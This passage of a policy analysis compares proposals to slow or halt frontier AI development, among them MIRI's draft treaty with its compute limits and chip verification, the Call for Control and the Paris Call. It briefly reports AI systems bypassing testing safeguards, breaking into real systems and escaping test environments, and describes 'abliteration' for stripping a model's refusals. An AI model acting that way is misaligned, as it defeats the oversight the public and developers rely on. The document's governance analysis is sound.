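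Karpf's complaint about enforcement is harder to answer. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Those supervisors get results because a government can punish the bank, but METR has no power to punish anyone. Its ability to inform the public is also limited, because Anthropic could redact METR's October assessment of its research. A law with penalties would answer much of this objection. Amodei now wants a law, but in November his proposal was still an early outline.

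### Companies as an alternative to states

Companies can act faster than governments. Altman matched the promise on evaluators within hours, and six companies signed the White House accord less than three weeks later. Only a few companies develop frontier models, most of them in one country, and senior researchers at several of them had already signed the same letter. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote beside his signature that he would like the companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government gets involved.

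The companies' quick agreement, however, was on inspection, the least demanding part of the plan. Limits on progress are harder to agree on, because each company would be giving up sales while trusting its rivals to do the same. Competition law is also likely to be an obstacle, since rivals that agree to hold back better products look much like a cartel. Sacks told the executives to agree among themselves, but doing so without the government's approval might break the law. Coordination among the companies would therefore need the involvement of at least one government.

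Chinese developers are probably no more than about a year behind American ones. If American developers slowed down enough to gain the year or two that Amodei wants and Chinese developers carried on as before, the American lead would be gone or nearly gone by the end of that time. The lead might last somewhat longer if, as American agencies allege, Chinese developers rely on distilling American models, because slower American progress would give them less to copy.

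Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, thinks even two years would not be enough. Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead allows, so an international agreement is probably necessary. The group wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and China was determined to race, the group would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without losing.

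Amodei rejects that order of events. In his November essay he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that companies can build it safely. He still wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls", the combination Beijing had objected to in September.

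## Proposals for a moratorium or a treaty to halt development

Campaigners have called since 2023 for the kind of halt that Amodei calls infeasible. The companies have offered to slow down if their rivals do too, but most proposals from outside the industry would have governments stop every developer. The shortest proposed halt would have lasted six months, and the longest could last decades.

### Three public appeals

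The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published the first well-known proposal in March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. Its open letter asked every AI developer to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, so that developers and outside experts could write shared safety rules. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not stop quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk, who announced his own AI company that July. No leading developer paused, and no government imposed a moratorium.

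The same institute organised the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025. Its signatories, who include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, want to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports building it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said this was not "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", according to The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*. Developers could indeed keep building models stronger than today's as long as they stopped short of superintelligence, but nobody knows how to tell in advance where superintelligence begins.

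The broadest demand came on 29 September 2026 from more than 60 organisations and experts, according to Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*. They want governments to halt the development, financing and sale of frontier models immediately and to start negotiating a binding agreement. They also want companies to stop deploying the models. The text, in Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026), gives five conditions for lifting the halt:

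- Independent assessors certify advanced models before release, and the models have working containment and shutdown mechanisms.
- Companies disclose their spending on safety, serious incidents and failed tests.
- Companies must prevent harm to human rights and the environment, and they and their executives face civil and criminal liability.
- Governments prohibit capabilities that nobody can reliably control, including recursive self-improvement that could outrun containment.
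- Governments strictly control AI in critical sectors such as health and finance.

Most of these are laws that a willing government could pass in a few years, so this halt could be much shorter than one that waits for scientific agreement. It would also be more disruptive because it would take existing products off the market. The signatories define frontier AI by its potential to cause severe or widespread harm. A regulator would have to turn that definition into a measurable limit before anyone could comply.

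The Future of Life Institute itself had asked for something narrower five days earlier. In *Statement*, its president, Aguirre (2026), called on every country to license AI systems, make companies and executives liable for harm, halt the most dangerous capabilities, in particular recursive self-improvement, and bar companies that fail basic safety requirements from its market. That last measure would suit a government that has no frontier developer to halt but has customers American companies want. Another appeal, *Red Lines*, seeks an international agreement by the end of 2026 on clear and verifiable limits to prevent unacceptable risks. Such limits need not halt development.

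### From appeals to a draft treaty

A treaty has to address enforcement, which an appeal can leave for later. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) was an early attempt at a legal text and drew on principles from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction, published a much fuller draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It sets out what the prohibition in the October statement might look like in practice.

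| Proposal | What would stop | For how long | Who would have to act | What would end the halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter of March 2023 | Training of models more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | All developers, or governments if they refused | The end of the agreed period |
| Statement of October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | No fixed term | Not specified | Scientific agreement on safety and strong public support |
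| MIRI draft of November 2025 | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence | Unlimited, possibly decades | The United States and China first, then nearly all states | A decision by the treaty's council |
| Demand of September 2026 | Development, financing, deployment and sale of frontier models | No fixed term | Governments, companies and investors | Five conditions on oversight, disclosure, liability, dangerous capabilities and critical sectors |

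### What the MIRI draft would prohibit

The draft limits training by the number of operations, the individual arithmetic steps that chips perform:

- Training a model with more than 10^24 operations is prohibited.
- For models that existed before the treaty, further training with more than 10^23 operations is prohibited.
- Training with between 10^22 and 10^24 operations needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, either of whom can refuse. It may use only methods on an approved list.
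- Training with fewer than 10^22 operations needs no approval.

Developers have already trained models above the top limit. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 operations, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10^24. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. A limit on training also closes the deployment loophole in *AI 2027*, because it applies whether or not a company releases the model.

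Under the draft, anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, the Nvidia chip it uses as a unit of measurement, would have to keep their chips in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. Owners would keep their property and could still run existing models. The 16-chip threshold follows from the training limits. The drafters assume an H100 performs about 10^15 useful operations a second, so 16 of them would take about a week to reach 10^22 operations but two years to reach 10^24.

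The restrictions on research are more unusual. They cover four kinds of work:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI, whether they make it more capable or much cheaper to train
- ways of spreading a training run over many small sites
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- more powerful or more efficient chip designs

The treaty body would prohibit some of this work and monitor the rest. States could not fund, teach or publish the prohibited work. Applied research, for instance on medical diagnosis, would continue. Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent the McMahon Act of 1946, which made whole categories of nuclear information secret by default.

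### Two governments in charge

The United States and China would be the only initial members of the Executive Council, which would run the treaty. The council would decide by consensus, so each country would have a veto. Together they would appoint the director-general, approve inspections and amend the treaty without a vote by any other country. They could also admit more members.

Scher and colleagues give a practical reason for starting with the United States and China. They estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

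The draft treaty offers little to the governments that complained about access in June. It would let states use models they did not train only with the owner's consent. The access lag would at least stop growing, because developers could no longer train stronger models. The treaty would therefore do much less for governments that want access to Mythos 5 than for those that fear the stronger models that would follow it.

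A state that refused to join would lose access to AI chips and to the equipment for making them. If it then worked towards superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, they could sabotage its systems by hacking, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. Any such action would have to be proportionate and stop once the threat was gone, and other members would agree not to treat it as a provocation. The drafters cite precedents including the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025.

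A state would remain subject to these rules even if it left the treaty. It would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters before leaving. States that declined to sign would therefore still have to obey the treaty's limits. The threat of force is least believable against nuclear-armed states, since bombing a Russian data centre could start the kind of catastrophe the treaty is supposed to prevent. Scher and colleagues themselves point to North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept its weapons programme despite sanctions.

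The treaty has no end date. Its drafters suggest lifting the restrictions after alignment research has succeeded for years, experts agree that the methods work, and controls on misuse are strong. A single, globally monitored project might then build more advanced AI. The treaty's articles do not include these conditions, so in practice the halt would end when the United States and China agreed to end it.

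### Counting and locating chips

Verification would start with an inventory of AI chips. New chips are easy to track because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates nearly all advanced AI chips and depends on a few suppliers such as ASML. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a declared data centre. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) consider such tracking technically sufficient today, partly because governments could shut the few factories if it failed.

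The chips already in use are harder to count. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Much of the rest can probably be traced too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

Knowing who owns the chips does not show where they are. Epoch AI has traced only 15% of them to specific buildings, though it looked only for large sites. Satellite images work well for finding sites of that size. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers, which stand out on a building of only 2,000 square metres. In one test, image-recognition software found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones.

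The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100s looks like that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container. Governments would need sales records, police powers and informants to find sites this small. The draft gives each state 120 days to find and declare every cluster above 16 H100s, which seems optimistic even for a state that wants to comply.

### Inspecting sites and checking what they compute

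Once inspectors know where a data centre is, they can watch it with existing technology. They can live nearby, install tamper-proof cameras and seal equipment, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does at nuclear plants. If they cannot tell what the chips are doing, the draft requires the operator to switch them off. A shutdown is easy to verify but would be expensive for everyone who uses the AI services running there.

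The draft also provides for challenge inspections of suspected sites, with access within 24 hours. Each inspection needs the council's consensus, so the United States and China could each block one on its own territory, although a refusal would arouse suspicion. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which the drafters modelled the provision, is stricter because an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council vote to stop it.

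Checking what a cluster is computing is technically harder. Scher and Thiergart describe the basic method, compute accounting, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025):

1. The operator keeps a register of everything its chips do.
2. A verifier reruns a sample of the declared jobs, in a data centre that both sides trust, and compares the results.
3. The operator shows that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a prohibited training run.

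The third step is hard under a limit as low as MIRI's. A cluster of 10,000 H100s could perform 10^24 operations in about 28 hours, or 0.3% of a year, so the operator would have to account for almost every hour of the cluster's use. Inspectors could also restrict the connections between chips, because training requires chips to exchange much more data than running a finished model does.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification. Three are technical: security features inside AI chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. A determined state could probably get around all three until researchers make substantial progress. MIRI's drafters thought in 2025 that secure monitoring features inside chips would take another two to five years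 to develop. The other three layers rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence services. Governments could use these now, though nobody knows how well they would work against a state that punishes informants.

### Watching for secret sites

A state could also hide one data centre and declare the others honestly. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that verification is most likely to fail in this case. They think that if a state actively concealed a site, other governments could not rule out a hidden cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. The table shows what hidden clusters could do, using MIRI's assumptions about chip speed and assuming that larger clusters work as efficiently as small ones.

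| Hidden cluster | How easy it is to find | Time to 10^24 operations | Time to 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 H100s | Fits in a shipping container | 4 months | 32 years |
| 1,000 H100s | Resembles an ordinary commercial building | 12 days | 3 years |
| 10,000 H100s | Visible to satellites unless concealed | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 100,000 H100s | Hard to conceal | 3 hours | 12 days |

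A cluster far too small for satellites to find could therefore break the draft's main limit within months. This would not necessarily be dangerous, because MIRI set the limit below the level it considered dangerous with 2025 methods. To train something a hundred times larger, a state would need either several years of secrecy or a site that others have a fair chance of finding.

Researchers are looking for more ways to detect covert AI projects. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 verification mechanisms, some of them intended to detect covert work. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers whether heat, sound or images would reveal computing clusters on the seabed.

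Secret research is harder to detect than secret data centres, because it may involve only a few people with ordinary computers. MIRI's proposal for detecting it relies on the small size of the profession. MIRI estimates that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical to frontier development. Governments could interview these people and keep track of where they work.

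### How efficiency gains loosen a fixed limit

The strongest technical objection to a limit on training operations is that developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. If efficiency improves by a factor *g* each year, then after *t* years a limit of *L* operations will permit a model as capable as one that once took *L* × *g*^*t*. Ho and colleagues estimate the gain at about sixfold a year in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a figure that *From AGI to ASI* (2026) also cites. At that rate, a limit of 10^24 would after two years permit a model as capable as one that once took 10^24 × 6^2, or 3.6 × 10^25. That is twelve times what DeepSeek-V3 took, so a treaty meant to stop models like DeepSeek-V3 would by then permit much better ones.

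If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, the treaty body would have to lower MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP to about 2.8 × 10^22 within two years to keep it equally strict. A cluster of 16 H100s, which nobody would be monitoring, could do that much computation in three weeks. Among four proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, the absolute limits range from MIRI's 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. The same efficiency gains would offset that thousandfold difference in less than four years.

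The rate is uncertain. *The Closing Window* (2026) reports estimates from threefold to sixtyfold a year, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of roughly twofold to sixfold. After two years, threefold annual gains would make the limit equivalent to 9 × 10^24, and sixtyfold gains would make it equivalent to 3.6 × 10^27. Ho and colleagues checked their estimate by comparing individual models and found a median of about tenfold, but the results ranged from twofold to four-hundredfold, and they consider the method quite unreliable.

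A treaty that limits computing power might also slow gains in algorithmic efficiency. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that many improvements pay off only when developers also use more computing power. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) divides the 6,930-fold gain from 2012 to 2023 into a factor of 2,700 from improvements that depend on scale and a factor of 2.6 from those that work at any scale. The smaller factor amounts to about 9% a year. At that rate, a training limit of 10^24 operations would, after two years, permit the equivalent of only 1.2 × 10^24.

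This is probably too hopeful. A training run of 10^24 operations is large enough to benefit from many of the improvements that depend on scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also raises the possibility that any long-lasting limit on computing power would give researchers a new reason to improve smaller runs.

### The drafters' reply

MIRI's drafters accept the objection, and it is their main reason for restricting research. They assumed threefold gains a year and concluded that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if the gains continued. They also worry about sudden jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, by one estimate produced a 7.2-fold gain on its own, equal to about two years of progress at the threefold rate. They propose to stop the research that produces the gains, start with a low limit, and lower it if models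 improve anyway. The treaty body would test models from approved training runs for signs of progress. The director-general could tighten the limit immediately for thirty days, but extending the change would require the council's agreement.

Lowering the limit works best at declared sites, where inspectors are already present and can apply the new limit to the same chips. It does little about hidden sites, because each reduction extends the prohibition to smaller clusters, which governments are least able to find. The approach therefore depends on the research ban, which is also hard to verify. If the ban held gains to the slow rate, the limit would last for many years, but if a few secret teams kept up the sixfold rate, it would fail within two or three years.

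Some improvements do not require a new training method. Distillation can produce a comparable model with much less computing power. Fine-tuning an existing model typically takes less than 1% of the computing power used to train it, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). For a model trained with 10^25 operations, that is less than 10^23, so MIRI's draft would allow the fine-tuning with the inspectors' approval. Using more computing power for each answer can also improve a model's performance, and a limit on training does not restrict this.

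The need for a treaty to control how people use AI models, as well as how they train them, has grown since 2025. Scher and colleagues designed their treaty mainly to prevent training, because existing models did not obviously seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. They warned that a treaty would also have to control use once models could automate a substantial part of AI research. METR's October assessment at Anthropic suggested that AI might already be doubling the pace of progress there. A treaty signed now would probably need controls on use from the start, but Scher and colleagues did not know how difficult it would be to monitor what models are used for.

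### What happens when a halt ends

If companies keep building data centres during a temporary halt, they will have more computing power when it ends and can immediately train much larger models. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) notes a warning from the AI Futures Project that progress could then be extremely fast.

That paper also models when a pause reduces risk. In its scenario, a twelve-month pause at the start adds 0.028 to a cumulative measure of risk while developers wait, because the model they are holding could still cause harm, but lowers the risk added afterwards by 0.201. The benefit shrinks the later the pause starts, and a pause that begins after about thirteen months increases total risk. The paper assumes that risk rises in proportion to the speed of development. If it rises faster, the rush to catch up after a pause could cancel the benefit.

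MIRI's draft would let the council limit annual chip production so that companies could replace old chips and expand modestly but not build stockpiles. The 2023 letter had no such provision. The limit would matter much more in a halt lasting decades than in the six-month pause the letter proposed, but it would hurt the chip suppliers whose cooperation the inventory requires.

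## The Call for Control and the Paris Call

Since November 2023, governments have discussed frontier AI at a series of summits with aims far more modest than a treaty. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, hosted the first at Bletchley Park, where 28 states, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the technology's risks, as Dawn reported. The summit also produced a deal to vet companies' models before release and a plan for a global panel of experts like the United Nations' panel on climate change, according to Quartz. At the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, more companies presented safety frameworks, and governments backed cooperation between their new AI safety institutes. But the Seoul Declaration, which the UK government published, already placed innovation and inclusivity beside safety as goals. Governments and companies put off defining red lines, the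 levels of risk that require an international response, until the next summit, in Paris, according to TVC News.

France renamed the February 2025 event the AI Action Summit, and CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* explained that "action" mostly meant adopting AI. According to RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, experts had to present security threats and company safety frameworks in hotels around the city, while President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI. About 60 countries and organisations, including China, India, Japan and the European Union, signed the summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). The United States and Britain did not, as ThePrint's *Sharpening divide over global governance of AI palpable* reported. Britain complained that the statement was too vague about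 global governance and national security, and Anthropic called the summit a "missed opportunity". India held the next summit in New Delhi in February 2026 and organised it around seven themes, which it called chakras, including safety. The French AI safety group CeSIA titled its assessment *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* ("seven chakras and zero constraint for AI").

### What the leaders demanded in September

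By September 2026, the attack on Hugging Face and Amodei's essay had given leaders new reasons to talk about risk. On 21 September, two days before the UN Security Council debated AI, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched an appeal to keep the most advanced models under human control. The full text, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), has fewer than 250 words and contains three demands:

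1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols. These should include mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation by qualified people with enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and ensure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
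3. UN member states should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

The leaders cited the recent behaviour of AI systems as the reason for their appeal. They wrote that capable systems had bypassed testing safeguards and broken into real-world systems, and that scientists and executives feared development could outpace society's ability to manage the risks. They did not mention the June order or complain about outdated models. In *AI 2027*, fear of losing control of AI is accompanied by a grievance over access. Here, the fear alone was enough to unite 20 countries behind an appeal, though it did not unite them behind a pause.

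The first demand is weaker than "mandatory" implies because the leaders address it to companies, which can promise to test their own models but can't require their rivals to do the same. That would take a law, which the leaders do not call for. Eight of the launch countries belong to the EU, whose AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them. For the other twelve, the demand is a request to companies that are mostly American.

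The leaders also left "deployment" undefined, the loophole OpenBrain uses in *AI 2027*. A real company could take the word to mean public release and use an untested model internally for months.

The second demand matters most to countries without their own testers. It would give Kenya or Moldova, for example, evaluations they could trust. This may mean seeing the results of someone else's tests rather than getting access to the model, which is easier for a developer to accept. The demand does not specify who would report incidents to whom, or how quickly.

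### An institution to convene states

The third demand is the most ambitious, although the leaders ask UN members only to "explore" it. Stubb went further in the Finnish press release, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), urging UN members to act so that such bodies exist.

A capability threshold is a level of model ability, such as being able to break into well-protected networks without help. The leaders do not name any thresholds, and they do not say who would decide that a model had crossed one or what states should do after meeting. The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, by contrast, prohibits from the start any training above a fixed number of operations.

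Press coverage made the proposed institution sound stronger than it does in the leaders' text. *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ* (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, 2026), a report for the Norwegian broadcaster NRK, included a news agency's fact box describing a body that could summon states that cross the limits, which sounds like a court. In the leaders' text, a model's capability would trigger a meeting of states, even if none of them had broken a rule.

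Even so, states that wanted to halt development would need much of what this institution would provide: common standards, a way to verify compliance and a forum that meets when models reach a dangerous level. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July had similarly asked for the means to slow down to be in place before anyone decided to use them. The word "explore" commits governments to much less than building the institution, but if they did build it, a later agreement to pause would be easier to reach and check.

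### Pace and access in the call

The leaders do not ask for a pause or a slowdown. Støre came closest, saying in a comment released with the call that development of the most advanced models must proceed at a speed that keeps them under control. This would require a slowdown if development is already too fast, but Støre did not say whether it is.

Stubb said countries could compete, cooperate or take a third option, and that cooperation was the right choice. The third option is "withdraw" in the Finnish press release but "slow down development" in the Norwegian version that Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen quoted. If the Norwegian wording is more accurate, Stubb, one of the two initiators, regarded a slowdown as an alternative to his proposal.

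In the call, the leaders want stronger oversight, but only "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI". The June order had shown how a safety measure could widen that gap. The condition also fits badly with a broad halt, because taking existing models off the market would deprive everyone of their benefits, and stopping only new models would leave the present gap in place.

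### Who signed at the launch

Twenty-two people signed at the launch, representing 20 countries and the European Commission. Ursula von der Leyen signed for the Commission, and Finland's president and prime minister both signed. Eleven of the countries are European: Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway and Spain. The other nine are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates.

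Stanciuc (2026) reported 21 countries the next day in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, and Aguirre reported 22. Another country may have joined by then, but both numbers could also be counts of leaders, since 21 of the 22 signatories represented national governments.

The call remained open to other leaders, and France, missing at first, joined later. Le Monde Informatique noted France's initial absence in the headline of *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*.

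The United States, Britain and Japan did not sign at launch. Neither did China, India, Israel and Russia, the four countries that in *AI 2027* join the Europeans in demanding a pause, although this appeal was much milder than that demand. Of America's Five Eyes allies, Australia and Canada signed, while Britain and New Zealand did not. Because neither the United States nor China signed, the leaders were asking for control over companies based almost entirely outside their countries.

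On the day of the launch, an interviewer asked Norway's digitalisation minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, what an appeal would change. He conceded the point: "No, you may well say that." He argued that governments had little choice but to use every diplomatic and political tool they had, because a few companies in a few countries controlled the research frontier. That is a good reason to try an appeal, but it does not explain why the companies or their governments would comply. Norway could exclude a model from its market, as Aguirre recommended that week, but the Call for Control contains no such threat.

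Aguirre welcomed the week's calls for pacing and coordination as an inspiring groundswell but said the situation required practical solutions. On 28 September his colleague Mark Brakel responded to the Call for Control itself. In the title of his statement, he demanded pressure on companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately. Limits on how companies use AI to build its successors would directly affect the pace of development, whereas tests before deployment might not change it.

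### Macron's meeting in November

Seven weeks later, on the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum, Macron held a meeting about the subject his 2025 summit had pushed aside. Representatives of eight countries took part, along with international organisations, companies and researchers, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). About 50 people joined, some in Paris and many by video. They included Altman, Amodei and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026).

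The resulting declaration, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), cites the Call for Control as part of its groundwork. It is much longer and more favourable to industry in tone. The signatories begin with the economic and scientific benefits of AI and say they aim to lay the foundations for "safe adoption". They also agree on the need for a clear and predictable regulatory framework, which companies usually want as much as governments do. In the Paris Call, governments and companies made promises about their own conduct, whereas the September leaders had asked others to act.

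### The three commitments

Under the first commitment, governments, researchers and developers will set up a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. It will focus on misuse, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on models that act against their developers' intentions or escape control. An existing network of government evaluators would help make methods and results comparable and available to countries in different regions. The signatories also agree to publish their findings in a standard format and create a public repository, which could hold test protocols and results.

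Governments that depend on other countries' testers would gain from this. They must now wait for bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute to publish, and testers' methods may be hard to compare. But the promise covers only "non-sensitive findings", and the declaration does not specify who decides what is sensitive. If companies could redact findings as heavily as Anthropic redacted METR's October assessment, the repository might leave out the results that foreign governments most need.

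In the second commitment, on responsibility, the signatories promise "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight and with independent third-party evaluation. The promise is therefore only as demanding as those standards. In the EU, they include the AI Act's duties, which the Commission can enforce with fines. In the United States, the safety accord that Trump signed with six companies in September is voluntary.

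Governments also recognise the need for laws that clarify who is accountable for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders. The stated aims are to protect victims and to give AI companies legal certainty. Victims would want a rule that made companies pay, while companies might accept any clear rule.

The third commitment is to share information and warn one another early. The signatories say rapid alert systems are essential to stop a failure from spreading, and they want agreement on how to classify incidents. Information could pass between companies, between governments, or between companies and governments. It would cover cyber incidents, AI systems escaping control, and warning signs that appear before any serious harm.

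### Shutdown mechanisms and incident reports

The clearest duty in the Paris declaration applies to developers, who "commit to implement fail-safe mechanisms to shut down model operations within their control". These mechanisms, which include restrictions, pauses and shutdowns, must also work during training and internal use. This goes further than the Call for Control, in which the leaders require testing only before deployment.

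However, the duty is only to be able to stop a model. The declaration does not name any event that would require a shutdown, and it gives no outsider the authority to order one. OpenAI may already comply, since it has a central system for halting jobs. Being able to stop a model is not enough in *AI 2027*, where OpenBrain could stop using Agent-4 but decides not to.

The words "within their control" also exclude copies other people have downloaded. This matters for signatories such as the French developer Mistral, which publishes the weights of many of its models. Developers acknowledge the risk that users will remove a model's safeguards, including by "abliteration", a way of altering the weights so the model no longer refuses dangerous requests. But they want to preserve the benefits of open-weight development and promise no particular remedy.

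The declaration creates no comparable duty to report incidents. The signatories "recognize the value of strengthening existing reporting arrangements" and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. They set no deadline for reports and specify no incident that a company must disclose. A developer that concealed a model's escape from its test environment would violate the spirit of the declaration, but it would be hard to point to a promise it had broken.

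The table arranges the main provisions roughly from firmest to weakest.

| Subject | Who makes the promise | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown mechanisms | Developers | "Commit to implement" |
| Channels for whistleblowers | Governments | "Commit to offer" |
| Publication of test findings | All signatories | "Agree to publish" those that are not sensitive |
| Access for independent evaluators | Developers | Support "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
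| Liability for large-scale damage | Governments | "Recognize the need" for clear laws |
| Incident reports | All signatories | "Recognize the value" of stronger arrangements |
| Removal of safeguards | Developers | "Acknowledge the risk" |

The promise to whistleblowers is brief but could be important. Governments will offer confidential channels for employees to raise concerns about systemic risks without fear of retaliation, so a whistleblower like the one in *AI 2027* would not have to go to a newspaper. But most employees of the leading developers work in the United States, and a French or Canadian channel might not protect them from losing their jobs or being sued.

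Evaluators gain less, because developers must support independent evaluation only where appropriate and in a way "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that already chooses its own evaluators could continue to do so.

None of the provisions is legally binding. The Dutch government classifies the text as a diplomatic statement and the French presidency as a press release. The declaration sets no penalties and creates no body to check compliance. The signatories describe verification as one of the areas that urgently need results, but none of the three commitments explains how verification would work. The word "verification" does not appear in the copy in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), which probably reproduces an earlier draft.

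### Who signed the Paris Call

The Canadian copy lists six governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. By the next day, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. Some press reports still listed six that evening.

The two copies also differ in the companies they list. Both include nine: Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Cohere, Hugging Face and three smaller European companies, Black Forest Labs, Domyn and Synthesia. Only the Canadian copy includes a tenth, the Japanese developer Sakana AI. Neither government explains the difference, which may be a clerical error. The Canadian copy also names four civil society groups, including Yoshua Bengio's safety organisation, LawZero.

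Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI did not sign, nor did any Chinese developer. The declaration therefore covers two of the three American companies with the strongest public models. The United States did not sign, although Bessent had taken part in the talks, and neither did China.

Britain, which has experienced testers, and Japan, which is important to chipmaking, were added since September. Andy Burnham, who had become British prime minister since the June dispute, had said in September that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming presidency of the G20 group of large economies. Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) reports that after the Paris meeting, Britain planned to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027. The G20 includes the United States, China, India and Russia.

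Fifteen of the 20 countries that launched the Call for Control, including Germany, Spain, Australia and Singapore, were not on the Paris list, and neither was the European Commission. Their absence may reflect who was invited more than opposition to the declaration, because Macron's meeting was small and the declaration remained open to others.

### CeSIA's criticism

According to Stanciuc, CeSIA objected that the Paris Call was too weak. The companies had promised shutdown mechanisms and outside testing, but the declaration set no shared limits on risk, so a company could publish a worrying test result and release the model anyway. After Seoul, governments had set themselves the task of defining red lines, but they still had not done so almost two years after the summit where they should have finished.

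After the New Delhi summit, CeSIA had proposed an alternative, an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets nuclear safety standards and carries out inspections. The new body could set common red lines and check that companies observe them. CeSIA expects companies to abandon, circumvent or ignore voluntary principles. It admits that data centres differ from nuclear plants but argues that some of the same methods would work for AI. It also cites a declaration by 145 professors in Germany who asked for binding safety rules and an international agreement.

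The French government does not seem to have answered CeSIA directly. Macron had taken the opposite view on the day of the meeting, writing that everyone's commitment would guarantee safety. His case is that AI is moving quickly and the meeting secured immediate promises, while an inspection agency would take years to negotiate. An agency without the United States and China would also have few frontier developers to inspect.

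CeSIA is right that the declaration lacks limits, and a common evaluation framework will not set them by itself. But the framework could help make later limits enforceable, because governments first have to agree how to measure a capability. The Paris Call's usefulness will depend on how soon its signatories produce methods for doing this, and they have set no date.

### The two texts side by side

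| | Call for Control, 21 September | Paris Call, 9 November |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | Leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission at launch | Nine governments and nine or ten companies, with four civil society groups |
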